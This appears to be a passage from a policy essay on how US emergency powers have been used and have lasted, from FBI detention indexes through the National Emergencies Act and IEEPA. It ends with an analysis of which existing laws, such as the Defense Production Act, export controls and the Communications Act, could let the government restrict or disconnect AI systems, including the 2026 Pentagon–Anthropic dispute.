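| 1952 | 19,577 | Security Index |
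| End of 1954 | 26,174 | Security Index |
| Mid-1959 | 11,982 | Security Index |
| February 1969 | about 10,200 | Security Index |
| January 1972 | about 13,000 | Administrative Index |
| November 1975 | 1,250 | Administrative Index |

At the peak, the FBI had marked 11,033 people for priority arrest, and officials decided to halve the number to make the arrests more efficient. Most of those listed were Communists, but the index also included Trotskyists, who opposed the Soviet government, and Puerto Rican nationalists. Some people on the index worked for the United Nations or the Soviet news agency Tass. "Prominent persons" got a special review because they might present themselves as martyrs and embarrass the FBI.

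The index shrank after 1955, when the FBI tightened its criteria, but field offices kept the canceled cards. They would destroy a card only if the person became an informant or clearly broke with subversive groups. In 1956 these cards became the basis of a revised second list, the Communist Index, which the FBI renamed the Reserve Index in 1960. One section was for people who might influence others in an emergency, such as professors, union organizers, journalists, lawyers and doctors. An FBI document suggested including the novelist Norman Mailer and a history teacher who had lost a job after praising the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in class.

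According to GAO, people on the Reserve Index were not subject to detention but were to get priority for investigation "and/or other action" after the main arrests. The Church Committee found no sign that the FBI ever told the Justice Department about this second list.

### How a list for war came into everyday use

The FBI chose people for the index based on what it expected them to do in a war with the Soviet Union. No such war happened, so nobody could show that they would have stayed loyal in one. The FBI kept people on the index after years without any subversive activity, because the party might have told them to wait as "sleepers". Refusing an FBI interview counted against a person. By 1970 the rules required agents to list any witness who invoked the Fifth Amendment when an official body asked about membership in a subversive organization.

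Officials defended this as caution. After the 1950 act, the Justice Department told the FBI to arrest everyone listed if an emergency came before lawyers had reviewed the names, which would settle doubtful cases "in favor of the Government". Detaining some harmless people may seem justified if one missed saboteur could wreck a weapons plant. But as Biddle objected, the same reasoning justifies adding almost anyone, since there is always some chance that a person is dangerous. Officials who classify an AI system by what it might do in a future crisis will face a similar problem, although they can test a model repeatedly in simulated crises, which was not possible with the people on the list.

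Secrecy then made mistakes harder to correct, because people on the Security Index generally did not know there was anything to challenge. The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) contrasts covert intelligence work with the internment of Japanese Americans, who knew what the government was doing to them and could go to court. The internment did vastly more harm, but it was easier to contest because it was public.

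Review inside the government was weak too. In 1951 FBI officials pressed the Justice Department to check each name, partly so that nobody could accuse the FBI of "Police State tactics". The department agreed to put five officials in charge of the reviews, and Hoover responded by asking what information the FBI had on file about them. By 1955 the department still had not reviewed every case.

The list also gave agents a permanent reason to investigate thousands of people, even though the emergency might never come. Agents could arrest people quickly only if they knew where to find them, so field offices had to keep track of home and business addresses. By 1970, they were checking the addresses of the highest-priority people every three months and writing an annual report on each person.

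The detention program helped the FBI justify investigating the Nation of Islam, a Black religious and political movement. From 1953 to 1960, Justice Department lawyers repeatedly told the FBI that they lacked the evidence to prosecute the group under the Smith Act, because its leaders spoke of the government's destruction as prophecy and were not planning a revolt. The FBI kept investigating on the basis of the detention program and a separate program for screening federal employees, and the department asked it to continue.

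The Justice Department also found a use for the files that had nothing to do with a Soviet war. In 1967, after riots in several cities, a department committee planned a new unit to collect intelligence on civil disorders. The committee recommended using the detention program files, which had short summaries on about 10,000 people. The unit's computer records later included Coretta Scott King and the labor leader Cesar Chavez, though their names may not have come from the detention files.

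By then the FBI was creating new lists specifically for peacetime use. It started a "Rabble-Rouser Index" in August 1967, which had 1,131 names three years later. Another program put "key activists" under surveillance, and GAO found that the FBI also targeted them in its covert campaign to disrupt political groups.

These investigations had few visible results. The Church Committee found that after 1957 the government did not prosecute anyone under the laws against planning or advocating its overthrow, although these were the main legal basis for investigating subversives. GAO was more cautious, because constant surveillance might have prevented some plots, an effect nobody could measure. But the original fear had faded. By the mid-1950s Soviet intelligence was no longer recruiting many spies through the Communist Party, yet the index still had more than 10,000 names in 1969.

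### Repeal and a new list

Congress repealed the detention law in 1971. No president had ever ordered the mass arrests. The FBI discontinued the Security Index, then asked the Justice Department whether it could keep a list for administrative purposes only. In October the attorney general replied that there was no legal barrier.

The Security Index was succeeded by the Administrative Index, or ADEX, which was now meant to identify the people the FBI would investigate first in a national emergency. Its original criteria closely resembled those of the Security Index, but it also included the influential people from the Reserve Index, so it began 1972 with about 13,000 names, more than the Security Index had in 1969. The repeal ended the power to detain these people but left the FBI free to keep watching them. Hoover had needed to hide the list from the attorney general in 1943, but this time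 the attorney general approved it.

ADEX later shrank, partly because the required reports had become a burden. A review in 1972 limited it to people considered "currently dangerous", and new rules forbade listing anyone for lawful protest. Getting off the list could still be hard. In September 1973 a field office recommended removing a 63-year-old woman because nothing in her past or present activities suggested she was a danger. Headquarters refused, citing her former leadership positions and the lack of any sign that she had changed.

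The FBI ended ADEX on January 14, 1976, about six weeks before GAO published its study and three months before the Church Committee's final report. The timing suggests that outside scrutiny was a major reason. The FBI said it dropped most of its lists and similar programs because it no longer needed them.

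## Why did temporary emergency powers last for decades?

Two years before Frank Church began investigating the FBI, he became co-chairman of the Senate Special Committee on the Termination of the National Emergency, which studied emergency powers that were public. In 1971, Senator Charles Mathias had proposed studying what would happen if the government ended the national emergency that Harry Truman declared in 1950, during the Korean War. The Senate knew of no other national emergency still in effect, but the committee found four. Its *Summary of Emergency Power Statutes* (1973) lists Truman's declaration, Franklin Roosevelt's from March 1933 about the banking crisis, and two by Richard Nixon, one in March 1970 about a postal strike that lasted about a week and one in August 1971 about currency and trade.

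Together, the four declarations kept 470 provisions of federal law available to the president. These provisions included powers to seize property, send troops abroad, take over transportation and communications, and restrict travel. Presidents had never used most of these powers, but they could have started using them by issuing an order.

The emergency laws were all public, but nobody had a complete list of them. The staff of the Senate committee studying them knew of about 200 special powers at the start. According to the committee, which later renamed itself the Senate Special Committee on National Emergencies and Delegated Emergency Powers (1976), compiling a list by hand would have meant reading 86 volumes of statutes. The Air Force had put the federal code on computer tapes at a base in Colorado, so the staff searched the tapes for words such as "invasion" and "national emergency".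 Two teams then sorted through the several thousand results.

### From enemy property to foreign investment

The 1933 and 1950 emergencies both drew on the Trading with the Enemy Act, a law from the First World War. Congress passed 22 statutes in 1916 and 1917 that let Woodrow Wilson take control of private property for the war effort. It repealed many of the war powers in 1921 but kept the Act because the government still held a lot of property it had seized from enemy nationals. *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, 2024) traces the law's later history.

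Section 5(b) of the act gave the president wartime power to regulate foreign exchange, movements of gold and transfers of credit abroad. It expressly excluded credit transfers within the United States. Roosevelt used it to close the banks in peacetime, and most of the business he stopped was domestic. Herbert Hoover had considered doing the same, but his attorney general thought the legal basis was only a "shoe string". Roosevelt's proclamation cited the act by its date rather than its name, which would have been awkward in peacetime.

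Three days later, Congress passed a bill approving the closure. The House debated it for 38 minutes without printed copies, while the Speaker read out a draft. The bill extended Section 5(b) to "any other period of national emergency declared by the President", so presidents could now use it in peacetime.

Truman's emergency shows how broadly presidents could apply the new wording. He declared it in December 1950 and imposed sanctions on North Korea and China. The fighting in Korea stopped in 1953, but the emergency continued, and later presidents cited it for sanctions on Vietnam, Cuba and Cambodia. In late 1967, Britain devalued the pound, and Lyndon Johnson's government worried about how much money was leaving the United States. On January 1, 1968, Johnson used the Korean emergency as his legal basis for limiting how much American companies could invest abroad.

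This was possible because the statute required only that an emergency exist, not that it be related to the problem being addressed. One declaration therefore met the condition in every law with similar wording, including laws passed for different purposes. Dwight Eisenhower and John F. Kennedy likewise used Roosevelt's bank emergency to control the hoarding and export of gold.

In 1973, the committee's staff thought nobody had ended these emergencies mainly because the Cold War had made the threat of fighting seem normal. In its 1976 report, the committee put more blame on Congress, which had handed over one power after another without ever looking at the total. Both explanations are plausible, but Casey and colleagues give a more practical reason. By the 1970s, the sanctions on several countries and much of American international monetary policy legally depended on the emergencies. Ending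 Truman's emergency would have meant finding a new legal basis for the Cuban embargo or giving it up.

### What the National Emergencies Act requires

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in September 1976. It cleared away the old emergencies after two years, except where the government was still using Section 5(b). For new emergencies it set up a procedure, which the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) and Casey and colleagues describe:

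1. The president sends Congress a proclamation declaring the emergency and publishes it in the Federal Register.
2. The president names the statutes that the government will use. The declaration has no legal effect without this.
3. The emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it.
4. Every six months, each house of Congress meets to consider voting on whether to end it.
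5. Congress can end the emergency by passing a resolution. The president can also end it by proclamation.

The requirement to name the statutes responded directly to what Johnson had done in 1968. The government could no longer use an old declaration to invoke any emergency law in the code. But the president can name more statutes later by executive order, so the powers available under an old emergency can still expand.

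The act also doesn't define an emergency. Each emergency expires after one year unless the president renews it, and the president usually has the most to lose if the power lapses. Some experts think the yearly renewals have become a formality.

Congress dealt with Section 5(b) separately. In 1977 it again limited the Trading with the Enemy Act to wartime and passed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) for other emergencies. To use IEEPA, a president must declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The president can then block or prohibit transactions involving foreign property, but IEEPA grants narrower powers than Section 5(b) did. The House committee that wrote IEEPA said emergencies were "by their nature rare and brief".

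Even so, Congress let the existing sanctions on Cuba, North Korea, Vietnam and Cambodia continue under the old law if the president renewed them. Casey and colleagues find that members of Congress were more interested in improving future use of the powers than in undoing past abuses. That was a reasonable compromise, but it meant that restrictions dating from the Korean emergency stayed in force after Congress passed the law meant to end that emergency.

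### How much did the Chadha decision matter?

The usual explanation for the act's failure is the Supreme Court's decision in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). The act originally let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each house and does not go to the president. In *Chadha*, the House had voted to reinstate a man's deportation after the attorney general suspended it. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a bill and presenting it to the president. By that reasoning, Congress could not end emergencies by concurrent resolution either. Congress then changed the act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto, so ending an emergency over the president's objection takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

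This clearly mattered in 2019. Donald Trump wanted money for a wall on the southern border, Congress had repeatedly refused, and he declared an emergency to get it. Goitein quotes his explanation: "I didn't need to do this. But I'd rather do it much faster." Both houses voted to end the emergency, Trump vetoed the resolution, and supporters could not find enough votes to override him. Under the original act, the emergency would have been over. (Some members may have voted for the resolution because they knew he would veto it, but probably not enough to change the result.)

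But *Chadha* can't explain most of the record. For seven years before the decision, Congress could end an emergency by simple majority, but it never did so for an IEEPA emergency. According to Casey and colleagues, Congress did not try to end one until 2023. By then, each house should have considered a vote on the 1979 Iran emergency more than 80 times. Fear of a veto might have deterred members, but the act gives these resolutions priority, so a determined member could have forced at least a debate.

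Congress seems to have mostly approved of how presidents used emergency powers. It repeatedly told them to use IEEPA to impose sanctions, and some scholars defend the law as a quick way to carry out Congress's wishes. Goitein, a critic of emergency powers, also observes that presidents have treated IEEPA as a general sanctions law and that Congress has largely gone along. So *Chadha* removed a check that mattered only when Congress and the president disagreed, which was rare until 2019. In other cases, emergencies lasted because they continued by default and hardly anyone objected.

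### The emergencies in force now

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations from 1979 to late June 2026. About 47 were still in force then, judging by the renewal dates. Fortune (2019) reported 31 in force in January 2019. About half of the current ones are more than ten years old, and a dozen are more than twenty. Jimmy Carter declared the oldest in November 1979, when Iran was holding American embassy staff hostage.

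The fall in the number of emergency provisions from 470 in 1973 to 137 today is probably smaller than it looks, because people count these laws differently. Casey and colleagues, for example, put the number at 117 in 2024.

The total of 47 emergencies is less alarming than it sounds, because most are sanctions programs against foreign governments, terrorist groups or drug traffickers. Few Americans notice them. A country could reasonably have 40 sanctions programs, and the main objection is to calling them emergencies.

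Leaving old emergencies open has a drawback, though, because presidents can easily use them for new purposes. In March 2025, Trump expanded a 2015 emergency about Venezuela to impose tariffs on countries that imported its oil. In 2017, presidents were still adding to the emergency declared after the September 11 attacks. These uses are closer to the original emergencies than Johnson's investment limits were to the Korean War, and the orders are public, so the 1976 National Emergencies Act has achieved something.

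Presidents also used emergency powers to continue policies after Congress failed to renew the laws behind them. When the statute behind American export controls expired, presidents declared an emergency to keep the controls in force. The Brennan Center's list includes six such declarations between 1983 and 2001. The president renewed the latest of them in August 2025.

Some renewals look automatic. In 2014, the government ended the main provisions of a 2003 emergency about Iraq, but the president still renewed the emergency in May 2026. There may be a reason for that renewal, since a later order also relied on the emergency. An emergency about Iranian oil technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the previous renewal had come early and the next came late. The president then renewed it as if it had not lapsed.

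Until 2019, presidents were much more careful about declaring emergencies that did not involve IEEPA. Goitein counts five, all in response to sudden events such as September 11 and Hurricane Katrina. From 1981 to early 2025, presidents averaged about seven emergency declarations of all kinds per four-year term, and Trump declared about as many in the first month of his second term, according to The Spokesman-Review.

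### IEEPA in the courts

For a long time the courts gave presidents broad discretion under IEEPA. The most important early case was *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). As part of the deal that freed the hostages in Iran, the government had suspended Americans' legal claims against that country. The Supreme Court found that the text of IEEPA did not authorize this, but it upheld the suspension, partly because it took the law as a sign that Congress accepted broad presidential action in this area. If judges reason this way, Congress can enlarge a president's powers by tolerating their use.

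The tariff cases went differently. In February 2025 Trump used IEEPA to put tariffs on imports from Canada, Mexico and China, citing illegal drugs. In April he added tariffs of at least 10 percent on imports from almost every other trading partner, citing the trade deficit. No president had used IEEPA for tariffs in the law's 48 years. Small businesses and 12 states sued. The lower courts ruled against the tariffs in 2025 but left them in place during the appeals.

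On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not authorize tariffs. The government had argued that the words "regulate" and "importation" in the law gave the president that power. The majority replied that tariffs are taxes, and that the government could not name any other statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids taxing, so the government's reading would have made part of the law unconstitutional.

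Brett Kavanaugh made a good historical argument in his dissent. In 1975 an appeals court upheld Nixon's 1971 charge of 10 percent on imports under the Trading with the Enemy Act. Congress used nearly the same words in IEEPA two years later, so it presumably knew they could be read to allow such a charge. The majority thought one decision by a specialized court was too little to settle their meaning.

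The justices in the majority disagreed about whether a president needed clear permission from Congress to claim so large a power. John Roberts, writing for three of them, thought so and made no exception for emergencies. He noted that dozens of IEEPA emergencies were still running and quoted Robert Jackson's remark in the 1952 steel case that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Elena Kagan and two others thought the ordinary meaning of the statute was enough to decide the case, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains. Roberts's broader reasoning therefore isn't binding. But the Court had already rejected a similar emergency argument in 2023, when it blocked Joe Biden's plan to cancel student debt.

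The ruling limited what the president could do in an emergency but did not decide whether one existed. In March 2026, about a month after losing the case, Trump renewed the trade-deficit emergency. The government had by then collected more than $130 billion under the tariffs, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. Within hours of the ruling, it announced replacements under a section of the Trade Act that limits tariffs to 15 percent and 150 days, so the president at least had to exchange an open-ended power for a limited one.

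Who sues also matters. The Yale Journal on Regulation points out that companies such as TikTok can afford a serious lawsuit and can use constitutional arguments that a foreigner with few ties to the country cannot. Judges also tend to worry more about presidential power when it is used at home. An American AI company would have the same advantages. But the ruling did not affect IEEPA's powers to block and prohibit transactions, which are more relevant to AI than tariffs.

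### When emergency powers did end

Wilson gave up most of his wartime powers after the First World War and asked Congress to repeal the laws behind them. In 1947, Truman asked Congress to wind down many of the controls left over from the Second World War. Both wars had ended in clear victories. The Cold War had no such clear end, and Church's committee found that the emergency Truman declared in 1950 was still in effect in 1973.

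Repealing an emergency law also constrains presidents more than ending a declaration does. After a repeal, a president who wants the power back has to ask Congress for it. Ending an emergency under the 1976 act leaves the underlying statutes in place, so a president can use them again by declaring another emergency. Biden ended Trump's border emergency on his first day in office in 2021, and Trump reinstated it on the day he returned to office in 2025.

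Nearly half of the emergencies on the Brennan Center's list are over. George W. Bush suspended wage rules for federal construction after Hurricane Katrina and restored them eight weeks later. Congress ended the COVID-19 emergency by law in April 2023, three years after it began, according to CounselStack's *Declarations of Future National Emergencies*. Others, including those about Panama, Haiti and Liberia, ended when a foreign government changed.

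South Africa may be the most useful case for anyone writing a new emergency law. Ronald Reagan declared an emergency over apartheid in 1985, and the next year Congress passed its own sanctions law, which listed what South Africa would have to do to get the sanctions lifted. In July 1991, George H. W. Bush decided that it had done enough and revoked Reagan's emergency in the same order. South Africa was changing quickly by then and many people wanted the sanctions gone, so the list was not the only reason they ended. But it gave the president a reason to stop and made it harder to change the conditions later.

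The crisis behind Carter's Iran emergency also had a clear ending, when the hostages came home in January 1981. But the agreement that freed them also covered frozen Iranian assets and thousands of legal claims, and the emergency provided the legal authority to carry it out. Presidents have kept renewing the emergency, most recently in November 2025.

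## Which emergency powers can the US government use over AI today?

Congress has never passed an emergency law written for dangerous AI systems. A president who wanted to stop or get hold of one would have to use laws written for wartime factories, foreign sanctions, telephones and power plants. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a 2024 legal memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, concluded that a full system for tracking and licensing AI chips and the training and release of frontier models would need new legislation, but that several existing laws could support parts of one.

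Five powers matter most in an emergency.

| Power | What triggers it | Who decides | What it reaches | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | A finding that an action promotes "national defense" | The president, or agencies acting for the president | Contracts, materials, services, company records and subsidies | When Congress lets the act expire |
| IEEPA | A declared national emergency over a threat largely from abroad | The president | Transactions in which a foreigner has an interest | After a year, unless the president renews the emergency |
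| Export controls | A judgment that an export would harm national security or foreign policy | The Commerce Department | Chips, software and data going to foreign countries or people | No set date |
| Communications Act, section 706 | War, a threat of war or, for radio devices, a national emergency | The president | Communications carriers, wire facilities and radio devices | With the war or emergency, or sooner if the president chooses |
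| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | An emergency on the electric grid | The energy secretary | Power plants, grid operators and, lately, data centers' backup generators | On a date set in each order, which the secretary can extend |

Review works in nearly the same way for all five powers. No judge or member of Congress has to approve an order before it takes effect, so anyone who objects has to sue afterward.

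### Restricting AI under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War, and three of its seven parts, or titles, remain in force. Title I lets the president direct companies' orders and supplies, Title III funds new industrial capacity, and Title VII covers information-gathering and voluntary agreements between companies.

The Defense Production Act is easy to invoke because the president doesn't have to declare an emergency and Congress has repeatedly widened the definition of "national defense". According to the Institute for Law & AI, official guidance now says that agencies can use Title I against terrorism, cyberattacks, pandemics and catastrophic disasters. But the act has a sunset clause. Rozenshtein (2026) noted in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that Congress had last extended it through September 2026, so any use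 after that date depends on a further extension. Since 1950, four of the act's titles have lapsed, while the other three have been repeatedly renewed and now cover much more than military production.

In a 2023 executive order, Joe Biden used Title VII of the Defense Production Act to make AI companies report how they trained and secured their most powerful models and what their safety tests had found. Donald Trump rescinded the order in 2025. Critics had argued that the act was about production and could not be used to impose restrictions. The Institute for Law & AI thought this argument was weak, but noted that the government had mostly used the power for one-time surveys of an industry, whereas Biden's order required reports indefinitely.

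By May 2026 the Trump administration was considering a government review of frontier models before their release. Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires* that the Defense Production Act was an unlikely basis for making such a review compulsory. They see Title VII mainly as provisions that help officials administer the rest of the act. The two views are easier to reconcile than they look, because a demand for test results resembles the inspections of company records that Title VII has long allowed, while a demand for the unreleased model itself goes much further.

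Ball and Frazier proposed a voluntary version in which companies would give a government testing center two or three weeks with a new model before releasing it. If the tests showed that a serious cyber incident was likely to occur imminently, the federal cybersecurity agency could use an existing emergency fund to help hospitals, states and others protect themselves. The plan restricts nobody, but it includes no remedy if a company declines to take part.

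An order to stop work on a model would have to rely on Title I of the Defense Production Act. The priorities power lets the government require a company to fill its orders before anyone else's. The allocations power lets the president distribute "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions seem necessary. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that officials could try to reserve scarce AI chips for companies that meet licensing requirements, or order other companies to put different work ahead of potentially dangerous frontier models. It considers both steps unprecedented and unlikely. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government used the priorities power to get masks and ventilators made sooner. The institute says the allocations power has gone unused since the Cold War, while Rozenshtein counts some pandemic orders on medical supplies as a use of it. Neither source describes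 a case in which the government used the act to stop a company from developing a product.

Title VII is probably the act's most realistic route to a pause, because companies that are afraid of falling behind could slow down together. With the president's approval, competitors can make voluntary agreements to help national defense, and the act gives them a legal defense against antitrust suits. The institute's examples include agreements to pause larger training runs or to set a common pace for them. An agreement would not bind a company that refused to join.

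### The Pentagon's demand for Claude

The most serious known threat to use the Defense Production Act on an AI company was an attempt to loosen safety restrictions. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. Hegseth said the government might invoke the act if the company did not accept the Pentagon's terms by that Friday.

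The Pentagon originally agreed to a contract with Anthropic that barred the military from using Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. But in January Hegseth ordered that within 180 days all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use", and Anthropic would not drop its two restrictions.

Rozenshtein explains that the case depended on what the government was demanding. Nobody disputed that it could get priority over other customers for the product Anthropic already sold. The dispute was about the broader parts of Title I, which let the president allocate companies' services and require them to accept contracts. During the Korean War, the government used these powers to ration metals such as copper and aluminum.

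The more likely demand was for the same model without the contractual restrictions. The government could argue that it was asking for an existing product on different terms, and that the law lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions were part of its service, and that it didn't sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. The act's regulations help Anthropic, since they let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. But they also let the Commerce Department override both exceptions. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has studied the act's use on AI, thought neither side had "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thought the broad wording on allocations arguably favored the government.

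The government would have had a weaker case for making Anthropic retrain Claude to remove the limits built into the model itself, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's appeals court, has argued that if Congress wanted to make companies supply things they don't ordinarily make, it should have said so clearly. Some federal agencies take the opposite view. A similar dispute arose in 2015 and 2016, when the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, and a judge in New York refused to order it. But the FBI relied on a much vaguer law, so the Pentagon's position would have been somewhat stronger. Forced retraining would also raise an unsettled free speech question, because a company's choices about how its model behaves may count as its own expression.

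Rozenshtein adds that courts have become skeptical when the executive claims vast power based on ambiguous wording, citing that month's tariff ruling. But only three justices relied on that principle in the case, so it is uncertain how much it would have helped Anthropic.

Refusing an order under the act can be a crime, so Bullock expected Anthropic to comply under protest and immediately ask a court to block the order, which courts can sometimes do within days. The threat could also work without an order, because other leading AI companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, which left Anthropic isolated. Hegseth had also called Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the military needed its product badly enough to seize it.

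The episode shows a risk of using the Defense Production Act to make AI safer. Hegseth could have used the same broad wording against a company's safety limits that might let a president keep chips from a reckless company. The statute leaves the choice between these uses to the president.

### Does IEEPA reach an American AI company?

Lawyers seem to disagree more sharply about IEEPA, the law behind most sanctions. The Institute for Law & AI listed it among the particularly promising laws for overseeing AI, but Ball and Frazier dismissed it in a sentence, saying that courts would probably reject such a stretched reading.

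Ball and Frazier disagree with the institute mostly because they addressed different questions. Ball and Frazier asked whether a president could make American companies submit their models for review. IEEPA covers transactions that involve a foreign country or its nationals, so it is a poor fit for an American company training a model in the United States for American customers. The institute considered a partial system based on foreign dealings, such as requiring foreign companies to take safety measures before selling AI services in the United States and requiring American companies to pass a safety evaluation before selling subscriptions abroad.

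The second example could matter a lot, because a leading AI company would lose much of its market if it lost its foreign customers. To avoid this, it might accept a safety evaluation for all its models. So IEEPA probably can't directly stop an American company from developing a model, but it could put heavy pressure on the company.

Another obstacle is that Congress exempted "informational materials" from IEEPA to protect the exchange of books, films and the like. Nobody knows whether a model's weights count. If they do, the government could not use IEEPA to stop a company from sending them overseas. The Supreme Court did not address this question in its tariff ruling.

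The government has already used IEEPA for AI more than once. In August 2023 Biden invoked it to restrict American investment in Chinese companies working on AI, advanced chips and quantum computing. His AI order that October told the Commerce Department to make cloud computing companies verify their foreign customers and report those who might be training powerful models for use in cyberattacks. The cloud rule relied on an emergency that Barack Obama had declared over foreign hackers in April 2015, so Biden did not have to justify a new one. That emergency fit the new rule better than the Korean War emergency fit Lyndon Johnson's use of it, since the cloud rule was also about cyberattacks from abroad.

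### Compute controls as they stand

The compute controls now in force are export controls aimed mainly at China. Since October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has required licenses to send advanced AI chips there. These controls don't require an emergency declaration, because Congress put most export controls under a permanent statute in 2018.

Officials can still act as fast as they could under an emergency law. The bureau can send a company a letter saying that a particular export now needs a license, and the requirement applies at once. In August 2022, Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, got such a letter about sales to China and Russia. After the general rule came out that October, Nvidia altered its chips to fall just outside the limits. A year later, the bureau restricted the altered chips and waived the usual 30-day wait before a rule takes effect.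 Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, warned that if companies redesigned a chip to get around the limits, she would control it "the very next day."

The government has not enforced every control it issued. In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for chips and controlled the weights of some advanced models. That May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, leaving companies unsure which older restrictions still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance from May 31, 2026, which confirmed that exporters still needed a license to supply subsidiaries of Chinese companies, even those outside China.

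A Chinese company could still rent computing power from a data center abroad without importing a single chip. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, deals with this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out its main provisions:

- Exporters need a license for advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to those companies' subsidiaries.
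- Computing power counts as significant above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles. That is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022. Linked data centers count as one.
- The requirement also covers a later change of use, for example when a data center takes on a large Chinese customer after it has already received its chips.
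- Data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days to get a license, which gives them until mid-February 2027.
- Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand join the countries to which chip exports need a license, with an exception for qualifying American companies operating there.

The rule also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its category for model weights. The government tightened its control of chips but dropped its specific control of the models trained on them.

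The bureau published this as an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately, and the public can comment until January 19, 2027. The bureau is supposed to decide such matters, yet the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) The rule is an ordinary regulation, but it took effect about as quickly as an emergency order would have, and unlike a declared emergency, it doesn't have to be renewed every year to stay in force.

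None of these export rules limits how many chips an American company can buy for use at home, or what it can train on them. But the rules do cover some business activity inside the United States. Showing controlled software or data to a foreign citizen in the country can count as an export, and so can posting non-public data online. In June 2026, the government used export controls to order Anthropic to cut access to its own models.

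The government has the least legal power over models that a company has released for anyone to download. Export controls generally don't cover software that is already public. In the 1990s courts struck down export rules against publishing encryption software, because computer code can be protected speech. The institute thinks the government would have a better case for restricting model weights, since people can't read them and they serve only as instructions for a computer. No court had settled the question when the institute was writing.

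### The wartime power over networks

In principle, the Communications Act of 1934 gives the president a more direct way to disconnect an AI system. Under section 706 (also cited as section 606 of the federal code), the president can order communications companies to prioritize whatever traffic seems essential during a war. The president can also close or take over wire facilities during a war or the threat of one. A third power applies in any declared national emergency and covers radio stations and certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation.

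An AI system might fall under the third part because computers also emit such radiation. The Institute for Law & AI says "device" could arguably include most of the servers in a data center. But the statute also requires that the device be usable as a navigational aid over more than five miles, and a judge would have to accept that AI chips meet that requirement. Congress was evidently worried about enemy aircraft navigating by American radio signals. No president has ever used this part of the act, and the institute thought it unlikely that one would do so for AI.

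The parts on wires and carriers can more easily be read to cover the internet. Matthew Conaty, a legal scholar who has written about the section, told GBH that "carrier" meant telephone companies in 1934 but could now include internet providers. The government used an earlier version of the priority power in the First World War and has hardly used it since. Conaty also said that presidents, including Obama and Trump in his first term, had made the section part of their continuity-of-government planning. This fits the records of the Bush administration's review of presidential emergency action documents (PEADs).

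Ball and Frazier think that courts would reject the Communications Act as a basis for reviewing AI models, and they are probably right. In an actual emergency, using the Act to close a network would cut off everyone who used it, including hospitals and the people trying to deal with the problem. A company that obeys a priority order is exempt from legal liability for doing so, which gives it little reason to question whether the order was lawful.

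### Emergency powers to keep the electricity on

The government used emergency law repeatedly in 2026 to get more electricity, partly because AI data centers need so much of it. On April 20, Trump signed findings on the power grid, natural gas, coal and oil under Title III of the Defense Production Act. Northey and Marshall (2026), in *Trump invokes war powers to juice fossil energy, grid*, report that the findings let the Energy Department spend money that Congress had set aside the year before. In one finding, Trump called the grid's aging equipment a growing threat to national defense.

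An unnamed energy industry official connected the move to rising electricity prices amid the data center boom, and thought the administration was using the war with Iran as an opportunity. Public Citizen, a consumer group, called it an abuse of emergency powers to favor fossil fuels. Biden had also used Title III in ways that helped AI, including a March 2023 decision to support domestic production of circuit boards and chip packaging. Presidents can use Title III with little risk because it provides subsidies, which few people have grounds to challenge in court.

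On August 26 Trump declared a new national emergency under IEEPA over foreign-made equipment in the power grid. The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026) cites the growth of data centers and AI as reasons an attack on the grid would now do more damage. The order lets the energy secretary prohibit purchases of equipment connected to certain foreign countries. The secretary can also order equipment already installed to be disconnected, after considering whether this would endanger the electricity supply.

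The order is poorly suited to switching off a data center. Its list of equipment includes backup generators and battery systems, but it covers only equipment used in substations, control rooms and power stations, and the secretary must first find that foreign control of the equipment creates a risk. An official who used the order to stop a dangerous AI system would have to justify the action by that risk rather than by the danger from the AI.

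The Federal Power Act is the older and more practical law. Under section 202(c), the energy secretary can order power plants to run during an emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* counts 39 events in which the Energy Department used this authority between 2000 and October 1, 2026, 23 of which involved weather.

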